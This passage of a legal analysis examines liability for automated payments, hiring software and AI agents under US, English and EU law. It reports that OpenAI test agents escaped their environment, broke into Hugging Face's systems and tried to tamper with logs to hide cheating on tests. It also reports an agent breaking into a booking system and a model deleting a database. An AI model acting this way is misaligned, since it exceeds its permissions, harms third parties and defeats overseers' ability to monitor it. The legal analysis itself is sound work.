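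In *Choice Escrow and Land Title v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014), the Eighth Circuit appeal court ruled that Choice had to bear the loss. Passwords and computer recognition alone might have been inadequate by 2010, but the bank had responded to the new threat by offering dual control. The court rejected Choice's staffing excuse because the employee Choice had named was not authorised to send payments, and the two who were authorised could have approved a payment at different times of day.

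The court rejected Choice's argument that a reasonable bank would have a person examine every order for irregularities. BancorpSouth had about 400,000 checking account customers and made tens of thousands of transfers, so examining every order would have been impractical. Its employees saw orders only after the software had accepted them, and their job was to send each one to the right place. The payment's memo line read "invoice:equipment", which was odd for a company that handled property sales, but the court did not expect employees to remember every customer's business.

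The bank also had to show good faith. The court held that this requirement mainly concerns decisions left to the bank's discretion, so it applies less when software follows an agreed procedure. Whether the procedure was reasonable therefore matters more.

### What the rulings ask of a policy's author

Under *Patco*, a warning has to affect what happens next. A classifier that marked a tool call as dangerous but let it run would have the same defect as Ocean Bank's scores, or the 97 emails that Knight's staff did not read. Whoever writes a policy also has to consider how its parts work together. Ocean Bank made its more sophisticated check useless by lowering a threshold to $1, a change that looks cautious.

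Under *Choice Escrow*, a policy can run without a person reviewing each action if the policy's author offers adequate protection. A customer who refuses a stricter check that they understand and could reasonably use takes the risk. The policy's author needs a record of the offer and the refusal, such as BancorpSouth's waiver and emails. Leaving a vendor's default unchanged is not a comparable choice.

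The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because Ocean Bank's software had already picked out the few payments that needed a person's attention, while Choice wanted a person to examine all of them. The rulings do give banks some reason to avoid good detection systems, since a bank that buys one and ignores it creates evidence against itself. But a bank can't safely choose to detect nothing, because BancorpSouth won only after offering a strong alternative.

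Both cases involved thieves. A company would find it harder to disclaim a payment made by its own AI agent. Suppose the building firm gives an agent its bank login to pay invoices, and the agent sends $50,000 to a criminal because of a forged invoice. The firm would probably bear the loss. It gave the agent authority to pay, and even if this payment fell outside that authority, the bank would have verified it through its security procedure. Section 203 would not help the firm, because the firm itself supplied the login.

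The firm could protect itself by instructing the bank, in writing or another record, to reject any payment to a new recipient unless a named person approves it. If the bank ignored the instruction, it could not rely on its security procedure to charge the firm for the payment, unless the instruction arrived too late or conflicted with their agreement. The instruction has to be clear, since the Eighth Circuit treated Choice's email about foreign transfers as only a question.

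### Consumers who give an agent access

Article 4A does not apply to consumers' electronic payments, which are covered by the federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act and its implementing rules, Regulation E. When a thief uses a consumer's debit card, the consumer loses at most $50 if they report it within two business days, and usually no more than $500 after that. If they do not report the theft within 60 days of the bank statement, their losses from later transfers can be unlimited. The bank can hold the consumer liable only if it gave them certain information beforehand, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*. A consumer who fell for the same scam as Choice could therefore recover most of the money without showing that the bank's procedure was unreasonable.

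This protection covers only unauthorised transfers. The regulation, as reproduced in BankersOnline's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)*, defines these as transfers that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that bring the consumer no benefit. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave an "access device", unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the regulation, defines an access device to include a card, a code or other means of reaching the account.

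Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for merchants, describes the CFPB's official interpretation on lent cards in its guide *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026). If a consumer lends a card to a relative or colleague who spends more than agreed, the consumer is fully liable until they notify the bank.

It is unclear whether an AI agent counts as a "person" in this rule, but the consumer could lose either way. If it does, the exclusion applies because the consumer gave the agent access. If it does not, a bank could argue that the consumer made the transfer using software and so authorised it. The consumer would have a better case if the agent had found a card number in an unrelated file, as PocketOS's agent found its token, because the consumer would not have given it that access.

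Lawyers disagree about how much of this is settled. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's briefing, concludes that a user who gives credentials to a person or an AI system is generally responsible to the bank for the resulting transactions. In *New Reg E Liability* (2026), Lande warns banks that AI purchases could dramatically increase their liability. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group, considers it uncertain how the existing rules apply. Goodwin's reading fits the borrowed-card example better, but the CFPB has not confirmed it. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents when it checked in November 2026.

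The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) calls on the CFPB to update Regulation E, because consumers could otherwise lose their usual right to dispute a payment when an agent orders the wrong item. In August 2025 the CFPB asked who may act as a consumer's "representative", but that consultation was about access to financial data.

In November, Wells Fargo told customers that they are responsible for what their agents do with their money, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (*Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026). PYMNTS also reported that regulators have started to examine whether banks' liability policies for agents are unfair (*Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). A bank's terms cannot take away consumers' rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so the dispute is about whether those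 rights cover an agent's mistake.

Credit cards come under a different federal rule, Regulation Z, which limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. However, use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, and Goodwin argues that this could cover an agent that exceeded its instructions. A cardholder can also dispute a purchase that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. If the dispute succeeds, the seller usually bears the loss.

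### Signed mandates and the card networks' rules

A bank may know what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Bankers discussed this problem at a November conference, which PYMNTS covered in *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses it with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a user authorised.

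Google's original 2025 design had an intent mandate for the user's instructions, a cart mandate for the exact items and price, and a payment mandate for the bank and card network. Users could approve the final cart if they were present, or sign limits in advance and let the agent buy within them while they were away. Google donated the protocol in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group. Chargeflow describes the protocol's current records as checkout and payment mandates. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, developed with Google, similarly links a user's identity and instructions to the agent's action.

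Visa released a new framework for these purchases on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). According to Chargeflow's summary of the 24 October edition, a company offering a payment agent must verify the cardholder's identity and get consent before the agent acts. Instructions must have an expiry date, the agent may use only criteria the cardholder defined, and confirmation of each order must remain available for at least 120 days.

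Visa's rules also make the cardholder responsible for any action by the agent's provider. However, they cannot override Regulation Z, and they create no new procedure for disputes over agents' purchases. Goodwin adds that a provider that follows the networks' rules can still face a customer's claim that it broke its contract or exceeded its authority. Mastercard's published principles require clear instructions, secure credentials and an identifiable agent, but do not specify who is liable.

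TinyFish's *Market Pulse*, a newsletter from a software vendor, points out that the records Visa requires show what was processed but not the agent's reasoning. The missing reasoning matters most when the user's instructions were vague.

### A valid ticket with an impractical connection

Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags. Suppose a traveller in Lisbon authorises an agent to buy a ticket home to Denver on 12 May, for no more than $900 and with at most one stop. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket for $840 with an hour to change planes in Newark. The traveller, who had not seen the itinerary, disputes the charge.

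Suppose also that the payment system kept four signed records:

| Signed record | Signer | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Traveller | The route, date, price limit and maximum number of stops | Whether "one stop" implied a practical connection |
| Order | Travel site | The flights, price and refund terms it offered | Whether the traveller knew about them |
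| Payment mandate | Agent, under the traveller's earlier authority | That this payment was for this order | Whether the agent should have chosen it |
| Request to the travel site | Agent | Which registered agent placed the order | Whether its software searched competently |

The ticket cost $840, every signature was valid, and the agent obeyed every written limit. If the ticket had cost $950, software could have compared the order with the instructions and found that the agent had exceeded its limit. The traveller would then have a strong claim against the agent's provider, though not necessarily against the bank.

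If the traveller paid by debit card, Regulation E would probably not help, because they had given the agent access to the account. With a credit card, they could argue that they never accepted the purchase or that the seller did not deliver what it had agreed to, but the airline is offering exactly the flights ordered. If the card issuer refunded the traveller anyway, the seller would probably lose the money despite doing nothing wrong.

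That leaves a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin considers this area unresolved and says the result depends on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The signed instructions establish only the wording that the traveller approved. If the traveller had typed "get me home on the 12th, nothing too awkward" and the agent's software turned this into a form, an investigator would also need the original message, because the form may have dropped the condition that matters.

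The provider should bear most of this loss because it can build a minimum connection time into its software once, whereas few travellers would think to specify one. The official commentary to Article 4A gives a similar reason for making banks responsible for offering reasonable procedures: banks usually decide which procedures are available and are best placed to judge them. The provider could fairly reply that it cannot anticipate every preference, and that someone with only hand luggage might accept a tight connection to save money. That defence is good for an inconvenient departure time or an unpopular airline, but weak for a ticket that most passengers could not use safely.

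A final confirmation would strengthen the provider's position. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, requires users to approve each payment with a biometric check such as a face scan, although OpenAI plans to add pre-approved purchases. A traveller who approved a screen showing the one-hour connection would have little basis for a complaint. If the screen showed only the price and date, the face scan would prove that they approved a payment, but not that they accepted the connection.

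The European Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November, would let consumers require confirmation for every purchase, only for purchases that meet certain criteria, or for none. Under *Choice Escrow*'s reasoning, a traveller who understood these options and turned confirmation off would have a weaker claim. But a court would still have to decide whether the traveller had accepted the risk of an impractical ticket, or had only agreed not to check each purchase before the agent made it.

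## Workday and OpenAI: American lawsuits over software that acts

Under Article 4A, a business and its bank know in advance who bears a loss. No comparable law covers most of what AI agents do, so people who sue over an automated decision rely on older laws about negligence, discrimination, unfair business practices and hacking. These laws differ on whom a claimant can sue and whether the claimant must show that somebody meant to do wrong.

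### Air Canada's chatbot

Lawyers often cite the Canadian decision *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) on this subject. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt flew and then applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused.

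Air Canada argued it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

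The tribunal's reasoning would help the letting company's tenants if the company tried to blame its agent, but it settles little else about approved actions. The chatbot only supplied information, and Moffatt made the booking. Moffatt sued only the airline, so the tribunal did not have to consider who built the chatbot or who approved its answers. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the main record of the conversation was Moffatt's screenshot. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts.

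### Workday and the employers that use its software

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, is closer to automated approval because software allegedly turned people down without anyone looking at their applications. Workday sells a recruitment platform that scores and sorts applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has anxiety and depression, sued Workday but none of the employers using it. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

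Federal laws against discrimination at work cover employers and their agents, in the older legal sense of the word. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be such an agent if employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants or moving them forward. Mobley's complaint described this kind of delegation, alleging that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is more than applying an employer's own criteria by rote. Lin contrasted the software with spreadsheets and email programs, which employers can use in hiring without handing over any of the decision.

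Lin decided only that Mobley could continue his case, which is less than some descriptions of the ruling suggest. A judge considering whether to dismiss a case at this stage assumes that the claimant's factual allegations are true. Lin dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Workday did not find workers for employers, and his claim that it had discriminated intentionally. She allowed him to pursue a claim of disparate impact, which means that a practice harms one group more than others, regardless of intent, and that the employer cannot justify it.

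In May 2025, Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action, which other people in the same position can choose to join. It covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020 and did not receive a recommendation. Workday objected that its customers use the software in different ways. It also said that its tools had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period, so the group might include hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the reach of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep those people from hearing about the case.

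This certification is preliminary, and Workday can ask the court to break up the group once both sides have gathered evidence. Workday denies that its software discriminates and says employers control their hiring decisions. The case does not appear to have reached trial, and no court appears to have found that the software treated anyone unlawfully. The age claim also faces a legal obstacle on any appeal, because federal appeal courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that job applicants, unlike existing employees, cannot bring disparate impact claims under the age discrimination law. Those rulings do not bind courts in California.

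### A vendor beside the employer

Before *Mobley*, a vendor could argue that it only sold a tool and that the employer made the decision. The employer could argue that it could not have known what the vendor's software did. Both arguments would succeed in Lin's example of a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers did not intend to discriminate, so if the vendor could not be an agent, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

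The ruling closes this gap by adding a defendant. An employer remains responsible for its own hiring, and Workday may be responsible too. A contract that makes the customer responsible for all use of the software may still determine which company bears the cost, but it doesn't bind rejected applicants, who never signed it.

The reasoning depends on statutes that mention agents, so it would not apply directly to the letting company, whose tenants would probably sue for negligence. But the distinction between software that applies a customer's rule and software that takes part in the decision is useful for approval policies. The program that checked the letting company's allow rule did what the engineer had written, so its supplier would be much like the maker of a spreadsheet. Claude Code's classifier judges whether a user consented to a risky action, mostly under instructions that Anthropic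 wrote, so its role is much closer to what Mobley says Workday did.

Many products both apply the employer's rules and make their own recommendations. An employer might automatically reject anyone without a driving licence, then let the vendor's software rank everyone else. If the licence rule shuts out a protected group, the employer should answer for it because it wrote the rule, but the vendor has more to explain if the ranking is the cause. A record that contained only "rejected, 1:50 a.m." would show that the decision was fast and probably automatic, but an investigator would also need to know which features the employer had switched on, which criteria it had set and what the software recommended. In July 2025, Lin ordered Workday to identify the customers that had enabled a set of AI features it acquired with another company, HiredScore. Until then, many applicants could not find out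 whether those features had contributed to their rejection.

### What AB 316 bars and what it leaves open

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars the defence that an AI caused the harm autonomously.

The section keeps every other defence. A defendant can still present evidence that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was at fault. The claimant still has to prove a legal wrong, because AB 316 creates no new claim and does not make anyone strictly liable.

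The foreseeability defence could still let developers make much of the barred argument. The developer of the letting company's agent could not deny liability by saying that the agent chose the wrong folder by itself, but it could tell a jury that no careful developer would have expected that choice. Both arguments rely on the same unpredictable behaviour. Foreseeability is still the better test, because it directs the jury's attention to what the developer knew and which precautions it took. A developer that had seen similar mistakes in testing would have trouble arguing that this one was unexpected.

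AB 316 also doesn't say how several defendants should share a loss. Other California rules do that, and they can be hard on a defendant with a small share of the fault. Suppose the letting company were in California, and its agent used a badly labelled tool to close a tenant's request for a boiler repair. The tenant is poisoned by carbon monoxide, and sues for negligence. A jury awards $100,000 for medical bills and lost wages and $60,000 for pain and suffering, and divides the fault as follows:

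| Defendant | Share of fault | Most it could have to pay for bills and wages | Share for pain and suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letting company | 50% | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Tool registrant | 40% | $100,000 | $24,000 |
| Agent developer | 10% | $100,000 | $6,000 |

The tenant can collect the whole $100,000 from any of the three, though only once, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the others. Each owes only its own share of the $60,000. If the registrant has disappeared, like the publisher of postmark-mcp, the other two have to cover its $40,000 share of the $100,000, and the tenant doesn't recover its $24,000 share of the $60,000.

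The jury's percentages matter a great deal in this example, and AB 316 contains no guidance on how to set them. The jury would have to base them on evidence about who wrote the allow rule, who labelled the tool and what each of them should have checked.

### Two suits over OpenAI's test agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and, without permission, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At least three lawsuits have cited the incident, but no court appears to have ruled on their claims yet.

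Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI's company and foundation in San Francisco on 29 September. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that LASST relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, the state's computer crime law. LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused others to do so, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". It is seeking a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, but no damages (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious.

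LASST cites AB 316 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents. This may be difficult because the law refers to AI that allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and the most obvious victim is Hugging Face. Section 502 similarly gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data. LASST may therefore have to show that it has a right to sue before a court considers who was responsible.

California does not face that difficulty in its own suit. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the same two OpenAI entities on 16 November under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and misleading business practices, and its public nuisance law, which covers harm to the community at large. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the incident was "entirely foreseeable". According to the state, OpenAI tested models it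 knew were dangerous, deliberately left out safeguards it builds into its public products, and did not monitor the tests properly. Meanwhile, OpenAI had assured the public that it kept such tests under strict control and constant oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California seeks broader remedies than LASST's injunction. It wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged nuisance and give up or restore money, and to impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The total would depend heavily on what counts as a violation. The state alleges that about 700 agents carried out some 17,600 actions against Hugging Face. Counting one violation per agent would make the penalty $1.75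 million, and counting one per action would make it $44 million. A court might instead count misleading statements or unsafe tests. Even $44 million would be small for OpenAI, so an order to change how it runs its tests would probably matter more.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and would keep working with the attorney general's office. Pointing to other laboratories is a weak defence to a claim about foreseeability, because if the whole industry knew that agents could escape from tests, OpenAI had more reason to prepare. The argument is stronger on the question of which precautions were reasonable at the time, since a court would probably compare OpenAI's with its competitors'.

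Four advocacy groups, including Irreplaceable Education Fund and Public Citizen, brought the comparison into court in *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They are suing OpenAI as well as Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX companies. They begin with the July incident and also allege others, including an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police.

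| Claimant | Defendants | Law | Remedy sought | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LASST | OpenAI | Computer crime law | Injunction | Showing that OpenAI acted knowingly, and that LASST may sue |
| Advocacy groups | Five AI companies | Unfair Competition Law | Injunction | Showing that the groups themselves lost money or property |
| California | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Injunction, penalties, an end to the nuisance, restoration or surrender of money | Showing that OpenAI's testing was unreasonable or its assurances misleading |

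### When the developer is also the deployer

LASST argues that OpenAI is "both the developer and deployer" of the AI. This makes the case simpler than most that involve an approval policy. OpenAI trained the models, built the test environment, chose the safeguards and started the agents. It cannot blame a customer's settings, as Cursor might in the PocketOS case. Hugging Face also had not agreed to any terms that put the risk on the user.

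The agents also got past OpenAI's controls, which were supposed to keep them isolated, rather than passing an approval policy as the letting company's deletion did. So the suits are mainly about whether OpenAI built and supervised those controls with enough care, and a court has little reason to decide whether the author of a rule or the people who relied on it are responsible.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes a much less serious incident in Australia, but one where responsibility is harder to assign. A man asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class, and the agent allegedly broke into the booking system and removed someone else from the class. He apparently hadn't asked it to break in. The model developer, the agent developer and the booking company may each have left out a precaution. A California court could stop all of them from arguing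 that the agent acted autonomously and still have no obvious way to divide the blame.

OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face's own security was partly at fault. California anticipates this by insisting that people who rely on connected computers should not have to bear the cost of protecting themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. That is persuasive between these two companies, because Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's tests and no way to limit them. PocketOS, by contrast, chose its cloud provider and could have read the provider's warning about backups. Hugging Face still had to protect itself against ordinary criminals, so a weakness that any competent attacker would have found could reasonably count against it if it sued for damages.

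Thompson's problem of many hands still applies within OpenAI. The state blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety, and the opening pages of its complaint name no individual who left out a safeguard or failed to watch a test. The complaint also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in California that lets a claimant add people or companies later. If the case ends only with the company paying, it will not establish whose job it was to monitor the agents.

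### The missing intent

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that the reports on OpenAI's incident would read like an indictment with a confession in it if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors cannot simply make that substitution, because the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires them to prove that the defendant knew, at the time of the access, the facts that made it unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to break into anything.

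An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have had criminal intent, and American courts can often attribute an employee's intent to the employer if the employee acted within the job and partly for the employer's benefit. An AI agent is not a legal person, so the law does not recognise it as having any intent that a court could attribute to OpenAI. A prosecutor would need to find a person who knew enough to have had criminal intent. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider charges under the Act as it stands.

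Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the company involved in the first incident could plausibly say it did not know its agents could do this, and that after several incidents, another one is at least "knowing".

That argument is strong on blame but weaker under the statute, because knowing that agents sometimes break into other systems is different from knowing that they are entering this one. The difference is smaller if a company repeats the same test with the same faulty controls, and it would almost disappear if someone saw the agents leaving and let them continue. General knowledge of the danger is much more useful in a negligence case, because it helps show that the harm was foreseeable.

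LASST faces a milder version of the same problem. California's computer crime law covers someone who causes access as well as someone who gains it, which fits a company that starts an agent, but the defendant must still act knowingly. AB 316 does not remove that requirement, because a company that says it did not know is disputing part of the claim rather than arguing that the AI acted autonomously. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, LASST alleges that OpenAI did know its agents were running out of control without proper safeguards.

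California alleges that in the weeks before the incident OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The difference between ignoring and missing them could decide LASST's case, because ignoring the signs implies having seen them, while staff who missed them may have been careless without knowing about the escape. California can allege both because its claims concern unsafe practices and misleading assurances, and do not require proof that OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's systems. Mobley's disparate impact claim does not require proof of intent either.

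Ohm told the senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law may already apply, but asked them to consider strict liability where agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, is planning a bill to make companies liable for their agents' attacks. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability under current law if they consider AI socially useful. Claimants would then have to show that a company was careless in its testing, monitoring or safeguards.

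### The FTC and the audit trail

The Federal Trade Commission can largely avoid the problem of intent, because the law it enforces prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices even if the company meant no harm. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, thinks it is fairly clear who is responsible for an agent. He said at a Reuters event on 25 September that if someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He added that "audit trails tell the real story", and in his view they show tools following instructions.

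That view is hard to apply to the July incident because the answer depends on how one describes the instruction. In its August report, OpenAI said that the agents were looking for answers to the tasks in an evaluation and were not following their assigned roles. An audit trail might therefore show both that they pursued the goal OpenAI had set and that nobody had asked them to enter another company's systems. Ferguson is right that OpenAI cannot treat the agents as strangers if they were pursuing its goal. But if every action in pursuit of a goal counts as following instructions, the audit trail will always show that the agent followed instructions, and it cannot distinguish a reckless instruction from a sensible one that went wrong.

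Ferguson has also said more about users' responsibility than about vendors'. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, recalls that in 2024 Ferguson opposed an FTC order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalise the developer of a general tool just because other people might misuse it, and the FTC withdrew the order after he became chairman. Together, his statements suggest that whoever gives the instruction should answer for the result. That principle is enough to assign responsibility to OpenAI, which instructed its own agents. It would leave a case like the letting company's unresolved, because the coordinator gave an innocent instruction and the harm came from a bad label and a bad rule.

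The FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to press reports that Zweifel-Keegan cites. It reportedly covers safety controls for agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents operated outside their test environments. The investigation does not establish that any of them broke the law. Zweifel-Keegan believes that Ferguson's emphasis on audit trails creates a de facto federal standard that will require companies to keep permanent logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits applied. Companies would be wise to keep such logs, but Ferguson's remark at a conference does not oblige them to, and the FTC has not yet brought a case that tests the idea.

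Logs are also of limited use to outsiders if the defendant holds them. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has been transparent. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked it to preserve documents about the July incident. A private claimant without subpoena power would normally have to sue and defeat any early motions to dismiss before seeing any of this material.

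Courts can sometimes infer fault without access to the underlying data. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if an autonomous car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone. A court might likewise infer that a test environment was inadequate from the fact that hundreds of agents left it. That inference would support a finding against OpenAI as a company, but it would not show which safeguard failed or who decided to do without it.

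The agents may have damaged the evidence. METR's president, Chris Painter, testified that the agents spent days trying to hide their cheating on the tests, including by trying to interfere with logs. An agent may have edited any audit trail it can access. Hugging Face used its own logs to reconstruct about 17,600 actions by the intruders between 9 and 13 July, and California now uses that count in its case against OpenAI.

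## English and EU law applied to one approved action

English courts have decided very few cases about harm caused by AI, and none appears to concern an automatically approved action. The best guide to how they would treat the letting company's deletion is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement of 7 July 2026. The taskforce is a group of lawyers and academics backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of England's most senior judges. The statement does not bind any court, but Whittaker notes that judges have cited the taskforce's earlier statements. The European Union has instead passed a new law on defective products, which applies from 9 December 2026. In England the tenants would most obviously sue the letting company, whereas the EU law is aimed at the company's suppliers.

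### The letting company in England

According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes within an AI supply chain, and negligence to govern most cases where no contract applies. The tenants have a contract with the letting company. If the company promised in that contract to keep their documents safe, the tenants need only show that it lost them, but if it promised reasonable care, they have to show that somebody was careless.

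The company is vicariously liable for its employees' carelessness but not for its AI agent's mistakes. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a party can be vicariously liable only for someone who is also legally liable. The tenants therefore have to show carelessness in a human decision made before the deletion, such as the engineer's rule, the manager's signature or the wide access token that the IT administrator issued.

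The tenants would not need to make that search if they were owed a non-delegable duty, because whoever owes one remains liable after giving the work to someone else. The taskforce's example is an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, which buys a diagnostic tool. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps to protect the patient. It would then have to seek a contribution from the developer.

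Such duties are rare. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) gives prisons, care homes and schools as places where they may arise. A company that holds scans of its tenants' passports probably does not owe one. The paper also describes the ordinary rule as covering harm from a contractor's negligence, so it is uncertain whether even a hospital would be liable for a defect that no careful developer could have found.

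In negligence, the company must meet the standard of a reasonable person in its position. The taskforce considers that a professional who fails to investigate an AI system before using it is likely to be in breach, especially if the system comes from an untested provider. The same reasoning would count against an engineer who trusted an unknown publisher's label.

The taskforce also considers leaving no human in the loop likely to be negligent. Read literally, that would mean every automated approval policy is probably negligent, including Claude Code's auto mode, which caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's human testers did. A court would more sensibly ask what kind of oversight suited the action. The company did not need a person to approve every plumber's visit, but a careful manager would have had someone test the clean-up tool on a spare folder first.

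The tenants' best claim may be under data protection law, which the taskforce's draft statement does not cover, as the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers notes in its response, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Under the UK's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must protect personal data against accidental loss as well as theft. People harmed by a breach of that duty can claim compensation, including for distress, and the company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. That would be hard to prove for a company that gave an agent power to delete everything and kept no backup.

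### The suppliers in England

A claim against the software firm that mislabelled its tool looks promising. A&O Shearman reports that the developer of a narrowly targeted application may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely to exist, go unnoticed by users and cause harm. A false "non-destructive" label fits that description.

It is unclear whether an English court would treat the deletion of files as damage to property or as economic harm. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?*, which discusses the draft statement, explains that liability for economic harm generally depends on a special relationship, in which one party has voluntarily assumed responsibility to the other. If the court treated the deletion as economic harm, the tenants would probably lose against the software firm because they never had any dealings with it.

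The letting company relied on the label, so it might sue the firm for a negligent misstatement, unless the firm's terms prevent this. A person at the firm wrote the label, so the case does not raise the taskforce's question of whether a chatbot's false statement counts as its owner's. The company's failure to test the tool could reduce its damages. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce's examples of shared fault, which include ignoring a supplier's warnings and failing to intervene when errors first emerge.

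Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, a company that has compensated someone can recover part of the money from another party only if that party was liable for the same damage. If the software firm owed the tenants nothing, the letting company could not use the Act against it and would have to rely on its contract with the firm or on the false label.

The agent developer sells a product for one trade, property maintenance, so it is closer to the tenants' harm than the model developer is. A&O Shearman highlights that, under the statement, a developer that has sent out updates to reduce a risk may be more likely to have assumed a duty of care. Few developers would gain by stopping updates, even though this seems to penalise caution, because stopping would make accidents more likely and might breach a duty they owed anyway.

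The taskforce thinks the model developer will usually not be liable for uses it could not foresee or that companies further down the supply chain did not test properly. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that a claimant may struggle to show its developer should have expected a particular one. A&O Shearman describes application developers as the "squeezed middle" because they may owe money to customers and be unable to recover it from the company that supplied the model.

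This reasoning is sound when someone uses a model in a strange way, but weaker when an agent deletes too much. A developer can foresee that an agent might choose the wrong folder without foreseeing that a letting company would use it. Before Anthropic's model deleted PocketOS's database, Anthropic had warned that the model took risky actions without permission. Tenants who sued a model developer should therefore argue that the kind of mistake was foreseeable, though the limits on recovering economic loss would still be an obstacle.

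### Causation when several people contributed

Under the usual English test of factual causation, a defendant's conduct caused a loss if the loss would not have happened but for that conduct. This test works well for the clean-up call, where a court could find that the broad rule, the false label and the wrong folder each caused the loss.

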